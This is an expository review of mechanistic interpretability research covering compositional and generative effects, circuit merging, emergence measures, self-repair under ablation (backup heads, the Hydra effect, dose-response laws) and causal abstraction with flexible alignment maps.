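Wentworth's critics point out that understanding the parts can sometimes lead to understanding the whole, even if it doesn't necessarily do so. Engineers regularly build very complicated systems that they can interpret, such as computers. Once a designer has built an adder out of transistors, she can forget the transistors and remember only that the adder returns the sum of its inputs. This remains true whatever she connects to it, as long as the voltages stay within the permitted range. Some critics take this as a reason to study circuits in neural networks, since low-level knowledge led to the higher-level description of the adder.

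Sceptics answer that knowledge of neurons has done little to help predict what a person will do. They also doubt that people understand complicated systems as well as the critics suppose. High-level descriptions, such as "the network learns", are easy to find but may not guarantee anything people care about.

The two sides agree about the extremes. A system with one part is as easy to understand as the part, and nobody understands a computer as a list of billions of transistors. For systems in the middle, much depends on the interfaces between parts. If the parts affect one another in only a few known ways, people can combine many of them before the system behaves unexpectedly. Engineers design an adder's interface and test that it holds, but nothing in training requires a network to have interfaces. Computers therefore show that understanding the parts can add up to understanding the whole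 in systems designed to allow it. Whether trained networks resemble such systems is an empirical question.

### Three points and two links

Category theory, a branch of mathematics about structures and the maps between them, offers a precise version of the problem. Elie Adam developed this version in his 2017 doctoral thesis to study cascades, such as contagion and power failures. Fong and Spivak (2018), in *Seven Sketches in Compositionality*, reduce his idea to an example with three points, a, b and c. A system is a way of connecting the points. Connections run in both directions and carry over, so if a connects to b and b connects to c, then a connects to c. An observer called Alice wants to know only whether a connects to c.

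1. System S links a and b and nothing else. Alice records "no".
2. System T links b and c and nothing else. Alice records "no".
3. She combines her two records by the rule that the answer is "yes" if at least one record is "yes". The result is "no".
4. Now she joins the systems before observing them. The joined system has both links, so a connects to c through b.
5. She observes the joined system and records "yes".

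Alice might be collecting reports from two local authorities, where a is an infected person and c is a vulnerable one. If each authority reports only whether the infection can reach c, both will say it can't, and Alice will wrongly conclude that c is safe. She would get the right answer if the authorities pooled their raw data.

In general, an observation has a generative effect when observing a joined system gives a different result from joining the observations of its parts. If s ∨ t is the system that results from joining s and t, and φ is the observation, this means that

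φ(s ∨ t) ≠ φ(s) ∨ φ(t)

for some s and t, where the ∨ on the right combines two observations. Adam and Dahleh (2019), in *Generativity and Interactional Effects*, also set some conditions. The order and grouping in which one joins systems must make no difference, and joining a system to itself must change nothing. Enlarging a system may add to what the observer sees but never take anything away, and every possible observation must have a simplest system that accounts for it. Alice's observation meets these conditions, since extra links can turn a "no" into a "yes" but not the reverse. Her combined records can therefore miss a connection but cannot invent one.

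Another of Adam and Dahleh's examples is closer to a neural network. Three connected nodes start out white, and each turns black once the number of its black neighbours reaches a threshold. In system A, the right-hand node needs one black neighbour, but no node turns black by itself, so all three stay white. In system B, the left-hand node has a threshold of zero and turns black at once, while the middle node needs two black neighbours and stays white. The joined system gives each node the lower of its two thresholds. The left node then turns black, which turns the right one black, and the middle node now has the two black neighbours it needs to turn black as well. Someone who had recorded only the final colours in A and B would expect one black node in the joined system, but there are three, because those colours don't reveal the thresholds that were never reached. Researchers who study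 a circuit only on the inputs for which it is usually active could miss some of its rules in the same way.

### What a richer observation costs

Adam and Dahleh consider it "ill-posed" to say that a system exhibits generative effects, because the effects depend on what the observer chooses to record. An observer who records everything never encounters one, since the record is the system itself, and neither does an observer who records nothing. The same pair of systems can therefore produce a generative effect under one observation and none under another. This agrees with Wimsatt's point that whether a whole exceeds the sum of its parts depends on how one divides it. It also means that showing a network cannot be explained by its parts requires showing that every usable description of the parts fails, not just finding one fact about them that doesn't add up.

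In the three-point example, Alice can solve her problem by recording the whole pattern of links. Fong and Spivak note that no observation that ignores b would be enough. She must also combine the records properly, because merging her lists of connected pairs would give her a–b and b–c but not a–c. To find a–c, she has to trace paths through the merged list. Merging alone can miss many more pairs. In Adam and Dahleh's example with four points and one-way links, one system has 1→2 and 3→4, and the other has 2→3 and 4→1. The merged lists contain four pairs, but the joined system is a loop in which every point can reach every other, which makes twelve pairs. A complete list of facts about the parts can therefore mislead someone who doesn't have the right rule for combining them.

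For three points, the richer observation takes little extra work to record. But in a network with n components, a list of all pairs has n(n − 1)/2 entries. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, which makes about 680 million pairs and more than eight trillion groups of three. A yes or no for each would not be enough, because the influence of one neuron on another has a strength and varies with the input. The complete set of weights is the richest observation and combines perfectly, but researchers already have it before they start.

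We need to know much less about each system if the systems meet in only a few places. Suppose two road maps share three towns, and someone wants to know whether a town on the first map connects to a town on the second. For each map, she needs to know only how the three shared towns and the town of interest connect to one another, however many other towns there are. Adam and Dahleh look for summaries of this kind for systems in general. They extract from each system an object that holds the additional information needed to work out what is observed when the systems are joined, and they remark that one usually could not reconstruct the system from this object.

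A transformer's residual stream is something like a narrow interface. In GPT-2 small, it consists of 768 numbers at each position in the text. But all the heads and neurons in that model's twelve layers share the stream, so a summary of one component may have to cover how it responds to many others.

### Joining circuits in a trained model

Researchers can test how well circuits combine by joining them. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained a transformer with about 58 million parameters on ten string operations. Given the string abc, for example, "copy" returns abc, "echo" returns abcc, "repeat" returns abcabc, and "shift" returns bca. "Reverse" and "swap" both return cba, but they differ on longer strings because "swap" exchanges only the first and last symbols. For each operation, the researchers searched for a circuit, a small set of neuron outputs that preserved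 the model's answers when all other outputs were replaced with averages. They then joined pairs of circuits by keeping every neuron in either one.

| Circuits joined | Task | Accuracy of each alone | Accuracy when joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat and reverse | Echo | Neither can do it | 78% |
| Swap and reverse | Shift | Both below the joined circuit | 33% |
| Repeat and reverse | Copy | 90% and 0% | 80% |
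| Swap and reverse | Reverse | 27% and 96% | 45% |

The echo result looks like a generative effect, since two circuits that fail separately succeed together. However, the full model performs such operations with more than 95% accuracy, and adding any neurons to the repeat circuit brings it closer to the full model. Crediting the reverse circuit in particular would require comparing its effect with that of adding an equal number of randomly chosen neurons. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that the union shifts the repeat circuit's activations towards those of the reverse circuit, which makes echo possible but leaves the repeat circuit somewhat worse at what it could do before.

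The last two rows are a bigger problem for adding circuits up. In Adam's theory, enlarging a system never hides anything that was observable before, but here extra neurons more than halved the accuracy on "reverse". The order in which circuits are joined also matters, because neurons outside both circuits take their average values from the first one. Joined circuits therefore violate two of the theory's conditions, and a researcher who knows how each circuit performs alone could overestimate or underestimate how the pair performs. Shared neurons are not a reliable guide either, since the circuits for "reverse", "swap" and "shift" overlapped more than most but did worse than other circuits on one another's tasks.

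These findings count against a conjecture in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) that, if a circuit is the minimum needed for a task, the merged circuits of two subtasks might stand in for the circuit of the combined task. *CircuitTree* (2026), which combines circuits for single speech sounds into a classifier for syllables, also reports that plain merging fails, because denser circuits dominate sparser ones and circuits interfere with each other. Describing the individual circuits was therefore not enough, and the paper joins them with an algorithm that adjusts for density.

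### Turning the failure into a number

The inequality in Adam's definition shows that an observation fails to combine, but not by how much. When the systems are vector spaces, the failure is easy to measure. Let one system be the horizontal axis of a plane and the other the vertical axis. Joining them means adding their vectors in every possible way, which gives the whole plane. Suppose an observer sees only what lies on the diagonal line y = x. She sees only the origin on each axis, but the whole diagonal in the joined system. Her separate observations combine to give only the origin, so they miss one dimension.

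Mathematicians call this a loss of exactness. A sequence of maps is exact if each map's outputs are precisely the elements that the next map sends to zero. For joined systems, the relevant part of this condition is that everything in the whole comes from the parts. The two axes and the plane satisfy this, but it fails once the observer looks only at the diagonal.

Li, Pardo Guerra and colleagues (2023), in *A Categorical Framework for Quantifying Emergent Effects in Network Topology*, apply this idea to networks. They represent each node as a vector space and each connection as a linear map, and they consider observations that leave out some of the nodes or connections. Their main tool is the derived functor, which they compare to a second derivative. A straight line has a second derivative of zero, and an observation that combines perfectly has a derived functor of zero. If every node has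 one dimension, the calculation reduces to counting paths. For a network G of which the observer sees only the part H,

E(G, H) = Σ_x (number of paths within H that start at a node fed directly by x),

where x runs over the hidden nodes. Suppose a hidden node feeds a visible node a, which feeds another visible node b. One path stays at a and another goes from a to b, so E is 2.

They tested the measure on random Boolean networks, in which each node is on or off and follows a random rule. Each network had ten nodes, each receiving input from K others. For each value of K, they ran 1,000 networks for 200 steps each, hid the nodes that were on less than 5% of the time once the network had settled, and averaged the results. As K varied, the path count rose and fell with a measure of information loss.

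This correlation is weak support, because the number of inactive nodes could explain it by itself. A node that is almost always off carries little information, and it also adds to the path count because it is hidden. Li and colleagues found that their measure largely followed the percentage of inactive nodes. The comparison is also odd because earlier researchers had defined emergence as the ratio of a network's output information to its input information. The information loss in this test is one minus that ratio, so the new measure of emergence goes up when the old one goes down. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved a link between the two. They also note that the linear maps leave out activation functions and that counting paths takes a long time in large networks.

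*Advancing Neural Network Performance through Emergence-Promoting Initialization Scheme* (2024) carries the measure over to feedforward neural networks and uses it to choose their starting weights. A node counts as active if its average activation over the data exceeds a threshold, and the measure is the number of paths from inactive nodes to active nodes in later layers. In a given architecture, the paper notes, the result depends only on how many nodes are active in each layer. For two fully connected layers with n₁ and n₂ nodes, of which a₁ and a₂ are active, it is

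E = (n₁ − a₁) × a₂.

When each layer has ten nodes, five of them active, E is 25 whether the network has learned its task or has random weights. E reaches its maximum of 100 only when the first layer is entirely inactive and the second entirely active. In a network of ReLU units with a threshold near zero, the first layer would then pass on almost no information about the input. E is well defined, but it cannot explain what a trained network has learned, even if starting weights with a high E made training faster.

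### Models that are interpretable by composition

One can also look for descriptions designed so that understanding the parts adds up to understanding the whole, rather than measure how far it falls short. Tull, Lorenz and colleagues propose this in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024). They draw a model as a string diagram, with boxes for processes and wires for what passes between them. The diagram shows how the parts fit together, but, as they point out, it does not by itself make the model interpretable. Someone has to give the boxes and wires a meaning that people can understand.

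Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) build on this proposal in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*. They require the meaning a component gets from its place in the diagram to match the meaning of what it computes. If a researcher labels a box "finds the subject", the function inside the box must find subjects. Decision trees and linear models satisfy this requirement throughout. For other models, the aim is to find a diagram in which as many boxes as possible satisfy it.

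Existing methods differ in the diagrams they allow, and each is blind to something as a result. Gauderis and colleagues compare five of them.

| Method | What it analyses | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | Which parts of an input affect the output | Differences between mechanisms that compute the same function |
| Attention-head analysis | The units that the architecture supplies | Functions that cross those units or occupy part of one |
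| Transcoders | A simpler substitute for each component separately | Regularities spread over several components |
| Attribution graphs | A simpler substitute for the whole model | A sure link back to particular original components |
| Weight-sparse transformers | A new model trained to have few connections | Any existing model that one wanted to explain |

They also ask that an explanation be detailed enough to reconstruct each component to within some tolerance ε, and say that reconstructing every component necessarily recovers the behaviour of the whole. That is correct when ε = 0, but small errors can grow as they pass through a network. If each of twelve successive steps can double the error it receives and add an error of ε, the final error could be as large as (2¹² − 1)ε, or 4,095ε. An explanation that approximately matches every part may therefore fail to match the whole, so the whole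 has to be tested separately.

Even a perfect explanation may be too long to use, so Gauderis and colleagues measure an explanation's length in bits. Their example is a linear classifier that takes 64 numbers and scores two animals and two colours, at 8 bits per weight and 16 bits per box or wire in its diagram. Described as a single matrix, it needs 2,096 bits. Splitting it into an animal part and a colour part that share a hidden layer adds 112 bits for boxes and wires but saves 384 bits of weights, which reduces the total to 1,824. Cutting the connection from the hidden layer to the colour part removes eight weights and a wire, which reduces the total to 1,744 and allows the colour part to be understood separately. The cut is valid only if those eight weights had no effect on the output, or a tolerably small one. The paper is theoretical and does not test the method on a trained language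 model.

Counting bits is one way to measure the burden of a richer observation. Smaller components have shorter descriptions but need more wiring, and Gauderis and colleagues accept that nobody could follow an exponentially large diagram. To argue that such diagrams are avoidable, they cite a theorem that any function a computer can compute efficiently breaks down into simple functions of a few variables each. The number of these simple functions grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Such a breakdown may still not be understandable to people. Logic gates are simple functions of a few variables, and Wentworth had roughly a logic-gate description of a trained network when he said that he did not understand it. For the pieces to mean something to people, Gauderis and colleagues rely on a conjecture they call explanatory optimism, which holds that humans can understand most of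 the important behaviour of an intelligent system. Their theorems do not depend on this conjecture or prove it.

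## What can ablation show when components compensate for one another?

Researchers usually find out what a component does by ablating it, but this can mislead them if other components compensate for the loss. Suppose a network's task is to output 1, and its output is the sum of three components, y = A + B + C. A writes 1, B writes whatever A leaves missing (B = 1 − A), and C always writes 0.

| Ablated | A | B | C | Output |
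|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose either of two components, A or B, is enough for the task. Removing one then changes nothing, while removing both destroys the behaviour. Someone who ablated them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. The interaction between them is the damage from ablating both, minus the damage from ablating each alone. If complete loss of the behaviour counts as damage of 1, the interaction here is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1.

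B and C also look alike as long as A is working. Both write 0, and ablating either has no effect. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component. A score cannot separate the two if it uses only a component's activity, the output's sensitivity to that activity, and the effect of ablating the component alone. Researchers could ablate combinations of components instead, but even the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 487,344 groups of three.

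### Direct and total effect

Comparing two measures of importance can reveal compensation. The total effect of ablating a component is the change in the output when everything downstream is free to respond. The direct effect is the change when the researcher holds all the other components at the values they had in the intact network. If Y is the output, z the component's original value, z′ its replacement and m the original values of the other components M, then

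total effect = Y(Z = z′) − Y(Z = z),

direct effect = Y(Z = z′, M = m) − Y(Z = z).

In the example, ablating A has a direct effect of −1, with B held at 0, and a total effect of 0. The difference is B's compensation. Comparing the two effects does not reveal every kind of backup. If A and B both always wrote 1 and the output could not exceed 1, ablating either one would have no direct or total effect.

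In a transformer, a component's direct effect on a token's score is easy to calculate. The final residual stream is a sum, so researchers can apply the final matrix to only what the component added. Most transformers first normalise the stream by dividing it by a number proportional to its size, and researchers keep this number fixed for the calculation. To find the total effect, they have to run the network again with the component ablated.

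An ablation's total effect can be smaller than its direct effect for two reasons. A later component may take over the ablated component's work, as B does, or it may have been cancelling part of that work and stop when there is nothing left to cancel. Researchers call both cases self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives an example of the second, in which one component adds x to a score and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x. Ablating the first removes both contributions, so the score falls by only 0.3x, even though the later component has not taken over any of the first one's work.

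### From backup heads to the Hydra effect

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found self-repair while working out the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete the sentence about Mary and John. The circuit has 26 attention heads, including the three name movers. They ablated heads by replacing their outputs with averages over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. When they ablated the name movers, other heads that had contributed little began to copy the name. They called these backup name movers. They also found two negative name movers, which lower the score of the name they attend to, and speculated that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

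Gong and colleagues measured how much the backups matter. In their tests, the correct name outscored the other name by 2.57 on average, and ablating all three name movers changed this margin by only 0.28. Ablating the name movers together with eight backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects. A circuit that left out the backups would describe the intact model well but would wrongly predict the effect of ablating the name movers. Wang and colleagues included the backups in their circuit, but it still failed their most demanding tests.

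They suspected that the backups came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favors redundancy. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla language model trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with the same layer's output from other prompts. They measured how the score of the model's preferred answer changed.

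For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablating a layer can also disrupt the layers that depend on it. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute more to the answer. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which often lower the score of the model's preferred answer, also compensated by lowering it less after an ablation. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

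When the researchers ablated early layers, later attention layers contributed more of the compensation than MLP layers did. At layer 23 of 32, almost all of it came from MLP layers that had stopped cancelling. The amount of compensation was also most predictable there, with the ablated layer's direct effect accounting for 92% of the variance. Much of the self-repair in this model therefore happened without another component taking over the ablated layer's role.

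The experiment shows that self-repair does not require dropout, although dropout may have contributed to it in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training occasionally breaks components by accident, which would have a similar effect to dropout.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda tested for self-repair by ablating individual heads instead of whole layers, using ordinary text from the models' training data, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's score after ablation minus the change in the head's direct effect on that score. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

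Several families of models showed self-repair in their later layers, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes there was hardly any, and sometimes the correct token's score rose after the ablation. For some heads, the direct effect was a poor predictor of how much the score would change.

Part of the self-repair came from normalisation. A head that strongly promotes the right token often writes in a similar direction to other components, so removing its output makes the residual stream smaller. The network then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything else. If S and S′ are the normalising numbers before and after the ablation, and no later component changes,

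change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

Suppose the original score is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, instead of −0.5, so a 2% change in the size of the stream offsets more than a third of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but caution that the figure is only a rough guide. This effect is system-level because the size of the stream depends on all the components that write to it, yet one formula fully accounts for the effect.

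Another part of the self-repair came from neurons that stopped cancelling the head's contribution. A few neurons often accounted for much of this repair. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the last layer made up for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons differed from prompt to prompt. For a head in the smaller Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten largest contributors to repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined. The researchers concluded that self-repair probably has no single clear mechanistic explanation.

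Rushing and Nanda also consider a possible explanation for self-repair, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. It holds that each layer improves an estimate of the answer carried in the residual stream. If a name mover is missing, the name has still not been copied, and a later head can copy it. As evidence for this, the backup heads copy names in other kinds of text, and they start to do so in this task when they receive the stream that the name movers normally read. However, induction heads do not seem to undergo self-repair. Rushing and Nanda also warn that ablation can put a network into a state that no input would produce, so some self-repair may be a side effect of the experiment.

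### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has one main explanation. They propose that later components respond to an earlier component's signal all the time, and that ablating the earlier component reveals this response rather than triggering a new one.

In the opening example, B = 1 − A responds to every change in A. If B were instead a switch that wrote 0 when A was above 0.2 and 1 otherwise, ablating A would give the same result. Halving A would distinguish the two, because the original B would write 0.5 and the switch would still write 0. Weakening a signal by degrees is therefore more informative than removing it.

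Ahmad and colleagues did this in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral). They asked the models whether factual statements were true, using pairs of statements that differed in one detail, so that one was true and the other false. In each model they identified a "core" of one or two neurons that accounted for 53 to 57% of the model's preference for the right verdict. They then set the core to different doses of its normal signal. If a neuron's activity is a on the current statement and a′ on its partner, a dose λ sets it to

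a(λ) = (a + a′)/2 + λ(a − a′)/2.

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron's activity unchanged, 0 sets it halfway between its values on the two statements, and −1 sets it to its value for the opposite verdict. If the activity is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, applying these doses on the true statement gives 6, 4 and 2. Every ablation amounts to some dose, though not necessarily the one the researcher intends. Setting this neuron to zero is a dose of −2, which goes well beyond reversing the signal.

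The paper then measures how much a later direction, such as the output of one neuron, contributes to the right verdict at each dose. This contribution is the drop in the model's preference for the right verdict when the direction takes the value it would have on the partner statement, with the core still under the same intervention. A negative contribution means that the direction works against the verdict. The proposed law is

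E(λ) = own + gain × λ,

where "own" is the contribution at dose 0 and the gain says how strongly the direction depends on the core. A direction with a positive gain is a relay, because it passes the core's signal on. One with a negative gain is a counterweight. For one neuron in Mistral, own is about −0.39 and the gain about −0.40. It therefore contributes −0.79 in the intact model, −0.39 at dose 0 and almost nothing at dose −1. As the core's signal weakens, so does the neuron's opposition to the verdict, which looks like compensation although nothing has switched on.

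Of the 81 later directions that the core could influence, 68 had a gain reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. The researchers fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested them at +½ and −½, where they explained between 65% (Mistral) and 91% (Llama) of the variance. This is good evidence against a sharp switch in these directions, but it does not show that the response is exactly linear. Joining neighbouring measurements predicted the new values more accurately than the fitted lines did.

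Researchers can also partly predict the size of a gain from the weights. Ahmad and colleagues compared the vector that the core writes to the stream with the vectors that later directions use to read from the stream. Gains tended to be larger when these vectors were better aligned, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. Alignment does not show whether a direction is a relay or a counterweight, so researchers still have to intervene to find out. It also correlated about as well with the directions' contributions in the intact model as with their gains, so it is not a specific measure of gain.

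The researchers also tested the law on the name-copying circuit in GPT-2 small, whose components others had already identified. They varied the signal of two name movers and examined the ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the law, including five backup heads, and all seven were counterweights. Two other backup heads did not measurably respond, even at doses far beyond reversal. The tenth head, a negative name mover, had a curved response. This head depended on the name movers largely through the other negative name mover, and when the researchers controlled that one as well, the response became nearly straight.

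This suggests a partial explanation for the noise that Rushing and Nanda found. Their ablations used activity from randomly chosen text, so the dose would have varied from case to case, and different doses should produce different amounts of compensation even if the gains never change. In GPT-2 small, even replacing a name mover's output with its average put 40% of sentence pairs outside the range from −1 to +1 for one head, and 8% for another.

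The law has only limited support so far. The paper is a preprint, and its main experiments use one task with a one-word answer. The researchers chose the directions because their outputs promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong", so 68 out of 81 is weak evidence about components in general. Beyond a dose of −1, most responses level off and the law no longer holds. The counterweights also differ in importance. At dose −1, a single neuron in Gemma restored 17% of the lost preference on true statements and 25% on false ones, while the most prominent one in Llama made little difference.

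Compensation may also come from a component that has no coupling to the core in the intact model and becomes active only after an ablation. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that such a component would contradict their account in that setting, and their results do not rule it out.

### Does self-repair show a limit of causal analysis?

Some critics of mechanistic interpretability draw a larger conclusion from the Hydra effect by comparing it with multiple realisability, the idea in philosophy that different arrangements can have the same higher-level property. Money, for example, can consist of coins or of entries in a bank's records.

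1. Mechanistic explanations attribute a behaviour to particular components, and interventions are supposed to show which ones.
2. When researchers ablate an important layer, the network restores most of the output by other means, even without training that rewards spare parts.
3. The network can therefore realise the same behaviour through different computational pathways.
4. The behaviour does not belong to any particular set of components, so self-repair shows a limit of causal analysis itself and not just a shortcoming of current methods.

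The second step is not always true in the sense the argument needs. In many cases, as at layer 23 of Chinchilla and for the neuron in Mistral, the output survives because a later component has stopped cancelling part of it, not because the network has an alternative pathway to the behaviour. The ablation weakened both the original signal and the cancellation.

However, the dose law does not fully refute the argument. In the opening example, B = 1 − A follows the law exactly, with a negative gain, yet B can fully replace A. So a standing coupling can still be a second pathway. The backup heads in GPT-2 seem to be a real case, since they copy the name themselves. To confirm their role, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers while holding the heads their method had identified as backups at their original outputs. The preference for the right name fell sharply.

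Even then, step 4 does not follow. An account of the example that describes A, B and the rule connecting them predicts the output for every combination of ablations. This is an ordinary mechanistic explanation with two routes instead of one. Whether several different algorithms can describe one network equally well is a separate question. Researchers discovered self-repair through causal analysis, by comparing direct with total effects. Because of self-repair, we cannot infer that a component is unimportant from the fact that ablating it alone does little.

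Gong and colleagues show how to avoid that inference without testing every combination. They ablate a known set of components, then measure how much the effect of ablating each remaining component grows. This growth reflects all the interactions between that component and the set, but measuring it needs only two runs of the network per candidate, plus two shared by all. They tested whether the method could pick out the eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small, scoring it on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ablating heads one at a time scored 0.60, and the new method scored 0.94. The score fell to about 0.40 when they first removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so exposing the backups depends on removing the name movers in particular. The main limitation is that the method requires knowing which components to remove first.

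The critics' case, like holist arguments in general, would be stronger if a list of the couplings were no shorter than a list of the weights. The best evidence that the list would be that long is Rushing and Nanda's finding that different neurons compensate on different prompts. The Chinchilla results are evidence against it, since ablating one attention layer usually affected only a few later layers. If the dose law held on ordinary text, it would reduce much of the apparent complexity to a fixed gain for each pair of components, but Ahmad and colleagues have tested it only on true-or-false questions and the name-copying task.

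## When does a network compute a given high-level algorithm?

Even a complete list of a network's components and couplings would not include the algorithm they carry out together. Researchers often start by guessing an algorithm, such as "find the subject, then make the verb agree with it", and then ask whether the network follows it. One step of the algorithm may correspond to activity spread over a whole layer, so the claim that a network follows an algorithm can be system-level. Making this claim precise requires a definition of following an algorithm. The theory of causal abstraction offers one, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents this theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability.

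### Matching interventions

Suppose a network adds three digits, a, b and c. A researcher suspects it first forms S = a + b and then adds c. Correct totals are no evidence for this, since the network could also start with b + c or add all three digits at once. To test her hypothesis, she uses an interchange intervention. She runs the network on (4, 5, 6), records the activity she thinks carries S, and inserts it into a run on (1, 2, 3). If she is right, S changes from 3 to 4 + 5 = 9 while c remains 3, so the output should change from 6 to 12.

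If the network answers 12, the inserted activity can't carry only a, which would give 9, or the total, which would give 15. But this pair of inputs can't show which two digits the network adds first, because each digit is exactly 3 larger in one input than in the other, so any two would give 12. A pair whose three digits differ by different amounts can show this.

| What the inserted activity carries | Output after inserting it from (4, 5, 6) | Output after inserting it from (4, 6, 8) |
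|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 13 |
| a + c | 12 | 14 |
| b + c | 12 | 15 |

Causal abstraction requires such predictions to hold for a whole set of interventions. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Here L is the network and H is the high-level model, a set of variables with rules for calculating them. L_i is the network under an intervention i, and ω(i) is the corresponding intervention on H. "Run" returns the final values of all the variables, and τ translates the network's values into values for H's variables. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must therefore give the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the high-level model. In the example, both routes should give S = 9, c = 3 and an output of 12.

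The translation usually discards detail. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that takes four numbers and checks whether "x1 = x2" and "x3 = x4" are both true or both false. Two of its hidden units compute relu(x1 − x2) and relu(x2 − x1), which are equal only if x1 = x2. So τ maps this pair of units to a single yes-or-no variable and ignores how far apart x1 and x2 are. The network's second hidden layer has no counterpart in the algorithm. Causal abstraction is thus a kind of coarse-graining, and interventions test whether it discards the right details.

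### Finding the variables

High-level variables often don't coincide with neurons. Suppose one layer of the adding network has two neurons, h1 = a + b + c and h2 = a + b − c. Neither neuron alone determines S, but together they give S = (h1 + h2)/2 and c = (h1 − h2)/2. An alignment map, φ, is an invertible function that re-expresses a layer's activity in this way. Researchers can use it to intervene on S.

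1. She applies φ to both runs. For (1, 2, 3), the neurons have the values (6, 0), so S = 3 and c = 3. For (4, 5, 6), they have the values (15, 3), so S = 9 and c = 6.
2. She replaces S in the first run with its value from the second, which gives S = 9 and c = 3.
3. She applies the inverse of φ, which gives neuron values of (12, 6), and lets the network continue from there.

In practice, nobody knows φ in advance, so a method called distributed alignment search learns it. The method keeps the network's weights fixed and trains φ so that the network's outputs after interchange interventions agree with the algorithm's as often as possible. Researchers then test φ on new pairs of inputs and calculate its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. An exact abstraction would have an IIA of 100% across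 all the interventions it covers, but for most tasks researchers can test only a sample of them.

The map is meant to show what the network computes, but a sufficiently flexible map could learn during training to produce the right outputs by itself.

### Any algorithm fits if the map is flexible enough

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this risk is as bad as it could be. If φ may be any invertible function, then every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves the task, under five assumptions:

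1. The possible inputs are countable, which means that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activity in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, there is some activity that would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to give every variable of the algorithm a place in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
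5. The network gives the right answer on every ordinary input.

Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers almost surely satisfy the second assumption before training. The third can fail in language models, but this seems rare in practice. The theorem covers only interventions that insert values the network reaches on real inputs or under other such interventions. These are the interventions researchers normally use.

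The proof constructs a map, φ, that works like a lookup table. Because each input produces a different pattern of activity in a layer, φ can assign each pattern a code and put a version of that code in every coordinate. The coordinate for S then identifies the whole input, which determines a + b. Without an intervention, the inverse of φ restores the original activity and the network runs as usual.

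An interchange intervention, however, creates a combination that no ordinary input produces, with the code for (4, 5, 6) in the S coordinate and the code for (1, 2, 3) in the others. The inverse of φ is not yet defined for this combination, so the proof defines it to return activity that makes the rest of the network output 12. The third assumption guarantees that such activity exists, and there is enough of it to give each combination a different pattern, which keeps the map invertible.

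The same trick works for other algorithms, such as one that adds three digits by first calculating a − b and then adding 2b + c. After the same intervention, this algorithm predicts an output of 6, since a − b is −1 for both inputs. The proof would then use activity that leads to 6, which changes only the map and not the network.

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether maps like this can be learned. They trained a small network on a larger version of the equality task, in which x1 to x4 are lists of four numbers. With rotations, the IIA for an algorithm that checks the two equalities separately fell substantially in the third layer, as if these variables were hard to find there. With a flexible non-linear map, the IIA stayed close to 100% in every layer. The most flexible maps also gave an IIA above 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

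Sutter and colleagues also tested language models, using the name-completion task from the GPT-2 circuit and an algorithm with one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% on randomly initialised Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters.

These random networks violate the fifth assumption, so the problem occurs in practice even where the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem also covers cases where the problem did not appear in practice. For a third equality-task algorithm, which copies x1 and then calculates the answer directly, IIA stayed at around 50% even with non-linear maps. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps, because the network did seem to encode x1. A map that exists in theory may be impossible to find with reasonable amounts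 of data and computing power.

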